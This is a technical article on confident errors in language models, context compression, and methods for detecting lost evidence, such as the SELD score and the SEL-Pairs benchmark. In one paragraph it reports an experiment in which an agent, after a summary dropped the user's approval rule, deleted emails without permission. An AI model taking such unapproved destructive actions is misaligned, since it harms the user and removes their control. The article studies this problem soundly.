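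The probability of the first answer token can be compared directly with the loss. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child's text, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability above the threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. A probability just above 0.5 isn't very high certainty, but about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9, or a loss of at most 0.11. This agrees with the earlier evidence that post-training worsens calibration. Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its wrong answers as the smaller 9B version.

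Correct answers still tended to have higher certainty than wrong ones, so the loss is still of some use for these questions. Simhi and colleagues also checked that the confident errors it misses weren't just noise. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a confident error under at least one of the two texts had one under both. For random sets of wrong answers of the same size, the overlap was 4%.

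The text about Alice and Bob may invite mistakes, because it describes Alice as the smarter student and then has the model answer as Bob, who only needs to pass. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more ordinary prompts, including requests for help and instructions to be accurate. With realistic prompts and with instructions to be accurate, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 12% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

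With the everyday prompts, 9% to 43% of these errors were certain. These figures are shares of the errors, not of all answers. The base version of Mistral 7B made errors on 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and 17.6% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors affected roughly 0.9% of the known questions. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives about 3.6%.

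*HACK* also tests whether the models had the knowledge in these cases. It uses steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers but adds no new facts. On TriviaQA, steering fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly. This difference supports the paper's distinction between errors made despite knowledge and errors from a lack of it. But most errors in both groups remained, so steering can't be used to determine which kind a particular error is.

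### When the correct answer has several wordings

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) offers an explanation for why models make some errors even though they know the answer. It adds up the probability of all the wordings of the correct answer at the moment the model starts to answer. In experiments on Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer already had a substantial share of the probability in 16% to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' hallucinations, and this percentage rose with model size. The models concentrated the probability on one wording when they answered correctly, but spread it over several when they hallucinated.

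In the contract example, suppose a model has read the clause and gives "10" a probability of 0.25, "ten" 0.25 and "30" 0.40. The correct answer has a combined probability of 0.50, but greedy decoding picks "30". That answer has a loss of 0.92, so a loss threshold of 0.5 would flag it. If the correct wordings together hold 30% of the probability, a wrong answer can have at most 70%, which means a loss of at least 0.36. Splitting probability between wordings can therefore explain why a model gets a known fact wrong, but not errors made with a probability of 0.9 or more.

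### An invented owner

When asked "Who owns Perplexity?" (the company behind an AI search engine), the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave an invented name, "Jascha Stoever", with high probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *RePPL* to introduce a detection method that combines the loss with a measure of how the model uses the question. They don't report whether the model could answer correctly under another prompt, so the error may reflect a gap in its knowledge or a failure to use what it had learned.

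Their method has the model answer the question once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling. From the model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, it estimates how much each question token contributes to each sampled answer. For question token i, r_i is the standard deviation of this contribution across the ten answers, divided by its mean. With T₀ question tokens and a constant α, the inner score is

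$$I = \frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{i=1}^{T_0} \ln(1 + r_i^{\alpha})$$

The outer score O is the total loss of the greedy answer divided by the average length of the sampled answers. Apart from a minus sign, the final score is

$$(I + \varepsilon) \times O$$

where ε is a small constant. An answer with a low loss can therefore still look suspicious if the model draws on the question differently each time it answers.

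Across four question sets, this method had an AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.739 for perplexity. The gain was large on CoQA (0.852 against 0.666), which consists of conversations about a text, but small on Natural Questions (0.793 against 0.775). Huang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if its similarity in meaning to the reference answer was below 0.9, a strict limit that could penalise correct answers containing extra words.

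The method relies on differences among the sampled answers. If a model writes the same words ten times, its attention pattern is the same each time, so every r_i is 0 and I is 0. If the greedy answer is the same too, O is the average loss and the final score is ε times that loss. When a model repeats the same error confidently, the score therefore depends only on the low loss that the method was meant to correct.

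### Telling the causes apart

Suppose three models each give an answer with a probability of 0.95, and so a loss of 0.05. The first answers "10" because it read the notice clause. The second didn't see the clause and answers "30" because thirty days is the usual period. The third answers "Arctic fox", although it can name the polar bear, the correct answer, when the prompt is worded differently. The loss doesn't show whether a model knew the answer, defaulted to the usual case, or made an error despite knowing the answer.

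An evaluator can learn more by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. Adding the missing clause should correct the "30", as the source definitions corrected 209 of DeepSeek's 229 errors. Rewording the prompt may correct the "Arctic fox" without adding any information, but one rewording isn't enough to rule out such an error, since confident errors recur across prompts more often than other errors. Even an answer that stays the same after both changes may be a default that happens to be right. For example, the reader model that answers "the right" without the travel guide's sentence about driving will give the same answer when the sentence is restored.

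## How is a compressed context tested for lost information?

In the contract example, we knew whether the notice clause was in the prompt. Many real systems shorten a text before the reader model receives it, and nobody checks whether the clause is still there. But an evaluator can go back to the complete text, give the same model both versions, and measure what changes.

### Why and how systems shorten text

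Contexts are compressed mainly to save time and memory. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PoC*, timed Llama 3.1 8B on a text of 32,768 tokens. The model took 5.28 seconds to process the full text and 0.37 seconds after a compressor had cut it to a fifth of its length. The time fell by a larger factor than the length because a Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. The compressor needs about 28 milliseconds for every 512 tokens, so it would add about 1.8 seconds if it processed this text one piece at a time. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, note that the attention data Llama 3 8B stores for 128,000 tokens can take up as much memory as the model itself.

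Word pruning deletes individual words or tokens. Selective-Context, for example, scores each one by its loss under a language model and drops those that are easy to predict. If the scoring model assigned a high probability to a notice period of thirty days, "10" would have a high loss, so Selective-Context would tend to keep it. Sentence selection keeps whole sentences or longer chunks, often those that best match the question. A summary is new text written by a language model. Researchers call all three hard compression because the result is still text.

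Soft compression replaces the text with learned vectors, which the reader model processes as if they were tokens. xRAG compresses a whole passage into one vector. People can't read these vectors, so they can't check them for the clause. Other methods keep the text but reduce what the model stores about it. A Transformer caches intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so that attention can reuse them. Some of these methods delete the cached results for tokens that seem unimportant. Later tokens can't attend to the deleted results, but the remaining ones may still carry some of their content.

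### The same question with two texts

The basic test has four steps:

1. The evaluator asks the reader model a question with the full text and records the answer, along with the token probabilities if they are available.
2. The compressor shortens the text, and the evaluator asks the question again with the same model, instructions and decoding rule.
3. The model answers once more with no text at all, which shows how far it can get on internal knowledge.
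4. The evaluator compares the results over many questions.

The simplest method is to compare accuracy, but this requires an answer key and can hide changes that cancel out. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, tested GPT-5.5 on 184 HotpotQA questions, once with a compressed context and once with a context that kept both paragraphs needed for the answer. The model was right on 91.3% both times, but restoring the paragraphs corrected four answers and spoiled four others. Answer agreement, the share of questions that get the same answer under both texts, would count all eight changes and needs no key, but it doesn't show which answer is better. Sampled answers can also differ when the text is the same, so the evaluator has to know how often two runs with the full text disagree.

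*Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs* (Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues, 2025) shows why the run without any text matters. The paper tests Mistral 7B on texts compressed by either LLMLingua, which prunes words, or xRAG. For the two question sets, the table gives the share of answers that match the reference exactly. For summaries of scientific papers, it gives their similarity in meaning to a reference summary and their grounding, which a second model measures by splitting each summary into claims and checking how well the summarized paper supports them.

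| Text given to the model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Summaries, similarity | Summaries, grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.664 | 0.773 | 0.834 | 0.97 |
| LLMLingua | 0.306 | 0.727 | 0.805 | 0.62 |
| xRAG | 0.297 | 0.691 | 0.803 | 0.39 |
| None | 0.276 | 0.590 | – | – |

When LLMLingua compresses the text, the model keeps 94% of its full-text accuracy on TriviaQA. But its accuracy is 0.590 with no text at all, so the compressed text preserves only about three quarters of the gain from the full text. On HotpotQA's multi-fact questions, LLMLingua preserves 8% of that gain and xRAG preserves 5%.

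The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of control. Compression lowered the summaries' similarity to the reference by only about 4%, but xRAG's grounding score fell from 0.97 to 0.39 because the model was writing plausible summaries with many claims that the papers didn't support.

When Łajewska and colleagues removed the irrelevant HotpotQA documents before compression, LLMLingua scored 0.696 and the full text 0.772. They conclude that the compressor performs poorly on long, noisy texts. A simpler explanation is that it hardly compressed the shorter ones. With a budget of 350 tokens, it cut the average prompt only from 341 words to 312.

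### The likelihood of a fixed answer

Token probabilities can reveal a change that isn't yet large enough to alter the answer. The answer-likelihood drop measures this by scoring the same answer under both texts. With C for the full text, C̃ for the compressed one, x for the question and y for the fixed answer, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid \tilde{C}, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

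This is the answer's average loss under the compressed text minus its average loss under the full one.

The measure comes from *ContextCite* (2024), a method for context attribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) explains that such methods score each part of a context by its contribution to the response. To check the scores, researchers remove the highest-scoring parts and measure how much less likely the original response becomes. In one test from *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), removing the three highest-scoring segments lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.80 to 0.92, depending on the attribution method, while removing three random segments lowered it by 0.11. Because even a random cut has some effect, an evaluator needs a baseline like this before treating a small drop as a sign of lost information.

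In the contract example, the model answers "10" when given the full text. The evaluator keeps that answer fixed, lets the compressor remove the notice clause, and measures the probability of "10" again.

| Model | Probability of "10", full text | Probability of "10", compressed | Drop | Own-answer loss, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.97 | 0.15 | 1.87 | 1.61 |
| Strong default of "30" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.57 | 0.05 |
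| Strong default of "10" | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

For the model that defaults to "30", the own-answer loss didn't show that the clause was missing, but the drop is the largest in the table. The evaluator can measure the drop without an answer key, because the fixed answer is the one the model gave with the full text. (For a single token, the drop equals the long-short difference of Fang and colleagues if the compressor only cuts off the earlier text.) If the model defaults to "10", the drop is only 0.04 even though the clause is also missing, so a small drop doesn't prove that the compressed context kept the evidence.

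The result also depends on which answer the evaluator fixes. Suppose the evaluator had fixed "30", the answer the second model gives with the compressed text. The probability of "30" is 0.01 with the clause and 0.95 without it, so the drop in log-likelihood is −4.55. The drop is negative because the removed clause had made "30" less likely.

Averaging dilutes the drop just as it dilutes the loss. If the notice period appears in a 20-token sentence and compression affects only the number, a drop of 4.57 averages out to 0.23. A change in wording can also cause a large drop when no information is missing. If a summary changes "10 days" to "ten days", the model may copy the new form and give "10" a probability of only 0.03, a drop of 3.48. And if the model's answer from the full text was already wrong, a large drop shows only that compression made that wrong answer less likely.

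### Comparing whole distributions

The drop in log-likelihood is measured for one answer, so it can miss changes in the probability of other correct answers. Suppose a contract allows the tenant to send notice to either Lee or Khan, and the user asks for the name of one person who can receive it. With the full text, the model gives each name a probability of 0.48. The compressor then removes the mention of Khan. "Lee" stays at 0.48, "Khan" falls to 0.01, and the rest of the probability spreads over other names. An evaluator who scores only "Lee" measures a drop of 0 and misses the loss of Khan.

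Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, object to the loss for this reason. It depends only on the probability of one token and ignores other plausible continuations. They propose comparing the entire distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single token is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} p_{\text{full}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{full}}(w)}{p_{\text{short}}(w)}$$

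The sum is over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and each log-ratio is weighted by the token's probability under the full text. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. In the example with the two names, it is 1.76 if we treat all other names as one group, so it detects the loss of Khan.

In context length probing, a language model predicts each token of a document from only the last token before it, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023. Each prediction is compared with the one made from the longest context. A token's importance score is how much the divergence between the two falls when that token is added to the context. For example, in a passage that ends with someone being afraid of birds, the word "owl" many tokens earlier had one of the largest effects on the prediction of "birds".

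They tried this with GPT-2, its larger version GPT-2 XL, and GPT-J on eight documents. Most of the improvement in average loss came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but they became easier to predict as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens they were easier than common nouns. A model therefore often has to get names from distant text, and a compressor that drops this text may lose them.

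The KL divergence measures how much the output changes, not whether it gets better or worse. It doesn't solve the problem of the lucky default either. With all answers other than "10" grouped together, the divergence is 1.71 for the hesitant model, 4.33 for the one that defaults to "30", and 0.02 for the one that defaults to "10". It also registers a change from "10" to "ten". Cífka and Liutkus suggest that a score based on the generated token, such as its loss, may suit text the model wrote itself. The drop is easier to interpret for short factual answers with one correct wording, while the divergence is more useful when several answers are acceptable.

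### Sentences that survive without their context

Hu and colleagues used accuracy in a more targeted way. They identified the paragraphs that a question needs, then checked whether a compressor had separated them. In one of their examples, Tim DuBois was born in Southwest City, which lies in McDonald County. The compressor kept a passage about DuBois and the sentence that places Southwest City in McDonald County, but deleted the statement that he was born in Southwest City. The county's name is still in the prompt, but nothing connects it to DuBois. Hu and colleagues call this referential dangling. The missing definition of "Trademarks" in Wu and Xiao's contract is a similar case.

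This happens because hard compressors usually score each piece of text separately and keep the highest-scoring pieces that fit the length limit. Suppose there are three sentences of equal length and room for two. The answer sentence scores 0.9, an unrelated sentence 0.6, and the sentence that explains the answer 0.5. The compressor keeps the first two, although the answer and its explanation would also have fit, because the procedure gives no credit for keeping related sentences together.

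To measure how often this happens, Hu and colleagues used Beaver, a compressor that selects chunks by their similarity to the question, and had it keep 30% of each text. They tested it on bridge questions, in which one paragraph introduces a person or place and another contains the answer. When the answer paragraph survived, the other paragraph was missing in 34% of cases on HotpotQA and 54% on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They counted a paragraph as missing if no single retained piece contained at least half of its content words. This rule is rough, but people who checked 40 flagged cases found that the missing paragraph was necessary in 38.

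All six compressors tested had the problem on a shared set of HotpotQA questions, with rates from 32% for Beaver to 60% for LongLLMLingua. The compressors often failed on different questions. At least one method lost the link in 95% of the questions, but all six lost it in only 5%. Low relevance scores don't fully explain the deletions, because Beaver's similarity measure ranked the sentences that introduced the link higher on average than the answer sentences.

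Hu and colleagues then tested whether the missing paragraph caused the drop in accuracy. They put it back and removed at least as many tokens of text that didn't support the answer, so the prompt didn't get longer. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the affected questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Compressed | Paragraph restored | Both paragraphs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80 | 28.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
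| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 72 | 9.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% |
| MuSiQue | 102 | 14.7% | 49.0% | 47.1% |

The gain of 29 to 34 points is strong evidence that compression had removed necessary information. The swap also removed text that could have distracted the model, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the restored paragraph alone.

More capable readers still lose accuracy when a necessary paragraph is missing. On the affected MuSiQue questions, keeping both paragraphs raised GPT-5.5 from 77.5% to 86.3% and GLM-5.2 from 69.5% to 93.7%. Some of GPT-5.5's correct answers without the necessary paragraph probably came from internal knowledge or were inferred another way from the remaining text, so accuracy alone understates how much evidence was lost.

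The restoration in this experiment relied on labels that mark the necessary paragraphs, which a running system doesn't have. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to find deleted sentences that the remaining text depends on. Restoring the classifier's top three candidates raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points, while the retained share of the text rose only from 30% to 31%. Restoring random sentences raised accuracy by 2.0 points. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, so the evidence for the proposed repair is weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis.

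### Details that learned vectors lose

With soft compression, an evaluator can't check which sentences survived, so Łajewska and colleagues asked the reader model to write out the text encoded in an xRAG vector. On texts that xRAG hadn't seen in training, the reconstruction usually captured the topic but contained only 28% of the original names, numbers and other entities. The vector may still contain details that the model failed to write out, but the low HotpotQA scores suggest that the model couldn't use them to answer questions either.

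When the text was encoded sentence by sentence, training on single sentences and then on texts with one vector per sentence raised the share of recovered entities from 13% to 50%. Plain numbers, such as the length of a notice period, remained the hardest to recover, though their share rose from 9% to 50%.

Deng and colleagues studied gist tokens, special tokens whose cached states stand in for a longer stretch of text. At four-to-one compression, their best version of Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity only 0.1 higher than the uncompressed model's on Proof-Pile, a collection of mathematical texts. Its score on tasks that required exact recall of inserted facts fell from 93.9 to 40.6, while its score on answering questions with retrieved documents fell only from 61.8 to 60.6. Dilution again hides the damage to exact recall, so comparing perplexity alone would miss it.

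They found three patterns in the failures:

- The model divides a text into segments and compresses each in turn. It predicts tokens less well at the start of a new segment, and answers that begin there are much worse than answers that begin in the middle.
- Facts that don't fit the topic disappear first. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence that gave either the main subject of the text or an unrelated "Mr. Tree" a special food. At eight to one, the model recalled the food in 50.7% of cases for the main subject and 35.8% for Mr. Tree. At four to one, the difference was negligible.
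- The model can start to copy a long string correctly and then go astray. With identifiers of 32 digits, the share it copied correctly fell by more than half between the first four digits and the full string.

The second pattern is the most worrying for missing information, because a reader model can't guess an unusual clause. Also training each gist token to reproduce its part of the text raised the recall score from 40.6 to 62.0, still far below 93.9.

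Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *LatentPress* that a model can score as well with compressed text as with the full text. LatentPress turns a conversation or document into vectors that an unmodified model can read. They trained it partly by minimising the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the full text and with the compressed version. On LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past conversations, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.490 with the full text and 0.504 with a version 7.7 times shorter.

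This version, however, shortened only the assistant's messages and left the user's uncompressed. When Xu and colleagues shortened only the user's messages, accuracy fell to 0.087, even though the history was only 1.1 times shorter. The amount of text removed is evidently a poor measure of how much information is lost. A plain summary scored 0.184, but it was twelve times shorter than the original, so its score isn't directly comparable with LatentPress's.

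Results were less favourable for documents at high compression. On a set of long-document questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 47.9 with the full text, 58.0 with the text compressed four to one, and 40.3 at sixteen to one. Xu and colleagues had trained the compressor on questions from the same datasets, but the model given the full text had no such training, so the higher score at four to one doesn't show that the vectors preserved everything.

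The failures on these documents fall into six types. The model may say a question is unanswerable when it can answer it with the full text, wrap its answer in unwanted formatting code, write nothing, repeat itself endlessly, or include a marker from its reasoning format in the answer. It may also write a fluent answer with the wrong fact. In one case, the model answered "Homeless" when the correct answer was that the man was a guest in the home of the Mulvilles.

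Xu and colleagues treat only wrong facts as information loss and attribute the other five types of error to decoding or format. The distinction is useful because a lower score after compression needn't mean that a fact is missing. But they probably define information loss too narrowly. If the compressed context no longer contains the fact, "unanswerable" is the right response, and researchers train models to give it. Xu and colleagues give examples of each type but don't count how often each occurs, so it is unclear how much of the lower score comes from missing facts.

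### Setting a performance floor

Most compressors let the user choose how short the text should become. Zhao and colleagues let the user choose how much performance to keep. They define performance retention at compression ratio r, the share of tokens kept, as

$$p_r = \min\left(\frac{M_r}{M_1},\,1\right)$$

where M_r is the task score with the compressed text and M₁ the score with the full one. A small model predicts this retention for a range of ratios, and the system picks the shortest version whose predicted retention is above the floor. With a floor of 0.9, a repetitive text might shrink to a fifth of its length, while a dense one might keep most of its words.

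Their measurements show why a fixed compression ratio is risky. Averaged over a dataset, the score usually declines smoothly as the text gets shorter. For a single question, it often stays perfect until the compressor removes one critical piece, then falls to zero. A contract question would behave this way, because other deletions don't matter until the compressor removes the "10". On TriviaQA, however, the average score peaked when the compressor kept about 44% of the tokens, presumably because the original documents contain much distracting text.

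However, the floor is not guaranteed. On the five question sets, the mean squared error of the predictions was between 0.113 and 0.159 (a typical error of 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1), only 2% to 13% lower than using the dataset's average curve for every text. The predictor reads the text but not the question, so its predictions can't account for whether the user will ask about the notice period or about something that survived compression. Its predictions were better for summaries, with a typical error of 0.13 to 0.20, because the quality of a summary rarely depends on a single detail.

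### Summaries of an agent's history

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running programs. The record of its instructions, actions and results eventually fills the prompt. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex and most other popular agents handle this with compaction. When the record passes a set length, the agent asks a language model to summarize it, then replaces the record with the summary. OpenCode, another agent, can also delete the results of old tool calls.

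*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary can be safe for every later question. A summary is shorter than the original, so two different histories can have the same one. For example, two contracts might differ only in their notice periods, 10 and 14 days, and have the same summary, which mentions "a notice period". A model given only that summary can't be right about both contracts. A longer summary reduces the risk but uses up the space that compaction was meant to free. The problem is worse for agents than for systems that compress a text for a known question, because nobody knows, when the summary is written, what the agent will need fifty steps later.

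*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summarizing a context loses exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, while general patterns remain. It measures fact recall, the share of the original facts that a model can still state correctly from the summary. Asking about the facts directly avoids a problem with the paired test. Once an agent with the full history and one with a summary take different actions, they face different situations, so their later outputs are no longer comparable.

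Compaction is especially likely to drop the user's rules. In the experiments of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents kept track of their goal and progress because they could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. An agent can complete its task without a rule, so a benchmark that scores only the result can fail to detect that the rule is missing. There is also no reason to expect the agent's own-answer loss to rise, because an action that breaks a forgotten rule may be ordinary in a context without that rule.

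No other strategy consistently beat the agent's own summary, not even saving the entire history to a file before each compaction. Saving everything in principle loses nothing, but the agent would still have to realise that something was missing before it looked in the file.

Developers can also use paired runs to improve the compressor. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes a method that collects tasks on which an agent succeeds with its full history but fails with a compressed one, then uses them to revise the written guidelines for compression. The revisions can only cover the kinds of loss that caused failures in those tasks. A simpler precaution is to exempt some text from compression. The comparison in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) keeps the first prompt and the most recent turn word for word, which protects a rule stated in the first prompt but not one added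 halfway through the task.

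## Can lost evidence be detected when the answer stays the same?

In the contract example, the model that defaults to "10" gives the right answer even without the notice clause, so neither its answer nor the drop in answer likelihood shows that the clause is missing. Lei and Liu call this silent evidence loss. Their method for detecting it uses the answers the model didn't give.

### An unchanged answer without its evidence

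Under their definition, the compressed context must lack some of the text that supports the answer, and the reader model must give the same answer as it does with the original context. The answer doesn't have to be correct, and the remaining text may still be enough to work it out.

The loss does no harm as long as the same model answers the same question. It can do harm when another model reuses the text, as with the second reader of the shortened travel guide, which answered "the left". Lei and Liu tested for this by taking texts where deleting a key sentence had left one model's answer unchanged and giving them to a model from another family. In 6 of 10 pairings, the second model changed its answer more often than when an equally long, unimportant sentence was deleted instead. But its F1 score clearly fell in only 1 of the 10, so the evidence for harm is weak.

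An experiment with an agent shows more serious consequences. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user agreed. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The missing text was an instruction, not evidence for an answer, so Lei and Liu's definition doesn't cover it, but the danger is similar.

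Lei and Liu found that models often gave the same answer after losing evidence. They deleted a supporting sentence from a context and, in a separate run, an equally long sentence that didn't support the answer. In their development data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of cases. MuSiQue allows a stricter test because it pairs each question with a second context labeled as insufficient to answer it. With this context, the reader models still gave the correct answer to 18% to 22% of the questions they had answered correctly with the full one.

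These figures partly reflect how the questions are built. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) describes a question about the country that became independent when the Cold War started. A model can answer "India" without checking when the Cold War began, because only one passage mentions a country's independence. The paper estimates that XLNet, a large language model of the time, earned only about 18 of its 72 F1 points on HotpotQA by connecting several facts. If a compressor deletes the sentence about the Cold War, Lei and Liu count it as lost evidence even if the model never used that sentence.

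Text that seems unnecessary can matter once other text is removed. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested 51 HotpotQA questions by removing each of two supporting passages separately, then both together. In seven cases, neither removal alone changed the answer, but removing both made it wrong. If a text is compressed twice, the first compression could therefore remove one passage and pass an answer check, but leave the correct answer dependent on the other passage.

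### Comparing the answers a model doesn't give

Lei and Liu's score, SELD (Silent Evidence Loss Detector), uses the probabilities at the first token of the answer. It takes four steps:

1. Give the reader model the question with the original context and record the log-probability of every token in its vocabulary, just before it starts to answer.
2. Do the same with the compressed context.
3. Subtract the mean of each list from every value in it.
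4. Treat the two lists as vectors, calculate the cosine of the angle between them, and subtract it from 1.

With a_w and b_w for the centred log-probabilities of token w under the original and compressed contexts, this gives

$$\mathrm{SELD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_w a_w b_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w a_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w b_w^2}}$$

The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. It needs no answer key, labels or training.

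Suppose the vocabulary has only four words: "10", "ten", "14" and "30". With the notice clause, a model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Without it, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. The answer is "10" both times with the same probability, so the answer-likelihood drop is 0. But the second choice changes from "ten", another way to write the correct period, to "30", the usual number of days.

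The first set of log-probabilities is −0.11, −2.81, −3.51 and −4.61, with a mean of −2.76. Subtracting the mean gives 2.65, −0.06, −0.75 and −1.85. The second set, centred the same way, is 2.65, −1.85, −0.75 and −0.06. The sum of the products is 7.80 and each vector has a squared length of 11.01, so the cosine is 0.71 and SELD is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Without centring, SELD would be only 0.08, because log-probabilities are all negative and this shared offset makes any two lists look similar.

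SELD does not detect changes in overall confidence. Suppose temperature scaling with a constant of 2 halves all the model's raw scores. The four probabilities become 0.647, 0.167, 0.118 and 0.068. The probability of "10" is lower, but the relative spacing of the four log-probabilities is the same, so SELD is 0.

Lei and Liu compare SELD with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, it is

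$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The three measures rate the two changes in the example very differently:

| Change | Answer-likelihood drop | Jensen–Shannon divergence | SELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" and "30" trade places | 0 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Same pattern, lower confidence | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence weights each token by its probability, so a modest change in the top answer counts for more than a complete reordering of unlikely ones. Lei and Liu prove that this weighting fades at high temperatures. If V is the size of the vocabulary and JS_T is the divergence after dividing all the raw scores by T, then as T grows,

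$$8VT^2\,\mathrm{JS}_T \;\to\; \left(\lVert a\rVert - \lVert b\rVert\right)^2 + 2\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\;\mathrm{SELD}$$

where ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two centred vectors. The first term measures the change in confidence and the second the change in pattern. In the example, the limit is 6.42 for the trade of places and 2.75 for the lower confidence, so the order in the table reverses. When Lei and Liu raised the temperature from 1 to 16 on their development data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence came close to SELD at detecting silent loss. But in four of eight combinations of model and dataset, it became worse at detecting changed answers.

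Lei and Liu also adapted part of LUMINA, a method for detecting hallucinations in retrieval-based answers (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025). LUMINA compares a model's output distribution given the retrieved documents with its distribution given random ones. If the two are close, the model is making little use of the retrieved documents. The distance between them depends partly on how similar the tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) are, so a shift between near-synonyms adds little to the distance. Lei and Liu's version compares the original and compressed contexts instead, at the first answer token only, and uses the 100 most probable tokens under each. It leaves out LUMINA's measure of internal knowledge, so its results don't show how well the complete method would work.

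### Pairs of equal length

A detector could score well on compressed texts without reacting to evidence at all, because deleting more text usually removes more evidence and also changes the model's output more. Length alone can also affect performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) padded 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the contents of 970 questions exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the padding was only blank space.

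Lei and Liu therefore built SEL-Pairs, a benchmark that pairs every deletion of evidence with a control deletion of exactly the same length. In the first test, both deleted sentences come from the same paragraph, but only one supports the answer. A detector passes if it scores the deletion of evidence higher. A tie counts as half a pass, so a detector that measures only the amount of deleted text scores 50%.

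The test used 2,414 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and four reader models: Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B, Mistral 7B, and Olmo 3 7B. Some questions lacked a suitable control sentence for some models, which left 4,459 pairs. Lei and Liu fixed the inputs, the code and the two main comparisons before running any model, but didn't register this plan with an outside body.

Among pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, SELD passed 82.7%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence 70.3%, the adapted LUMINA score 66.7% and the answer-likelihood drop 53.9%. Answer agreement passes 50% by definition. SELD's lead over the Jensen–Shannon divergence ranged from 7.4 points for Olmo to 15.4 points for the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B.

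Lei and Liu acknowledge that looking only at unchanged answers puts the drop at a disadvantage, because it removes the cases that the drop detects best. They therefore give more weight to the comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Over all pairs, SELD still outperformed the divergence by 10.3 points and the drop by 21.7.

In one pair, the question asks whether Herbert Lang and Jason Goss were born in the same place. The first deletion removes the sentence that gives Lang's birthplace, and the control deletion removes a sentence about an expedition he led. Olmo answered "No" with the original text and after either deletion. SELD was 0.0034 without the birthplace and 0.0009 without the expedition. The drop was almost zero without the birthplace but 0.037 without the expedition, so it was wrongly larger for the control, as was the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

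Lei and Liu chose this case to illustrate the method, and SELD often fails too. In 528 pairs with unchanged answers, it didn't rank the deletion of evidence above the control.

### What else could explain the result

Supporting sentences tend to resemble the question more than other sentences do, so SELD might be measuring relevance instead of lost evidence. Lei and Liu tested this with six scores that use only the question and the deleted sentence, not the reader model. Simple word overlap passed 64.2% of the pairs with unchanged answers. The best score, from a trained reranker, passed 75.7%, which was better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Relevance therefore explains a good part of what can be detected. SELD was still 7 points ahead of the reranker on average, but for Qwen2.5 1.5B the lead was only 2.4 points, too small to rule out chance.

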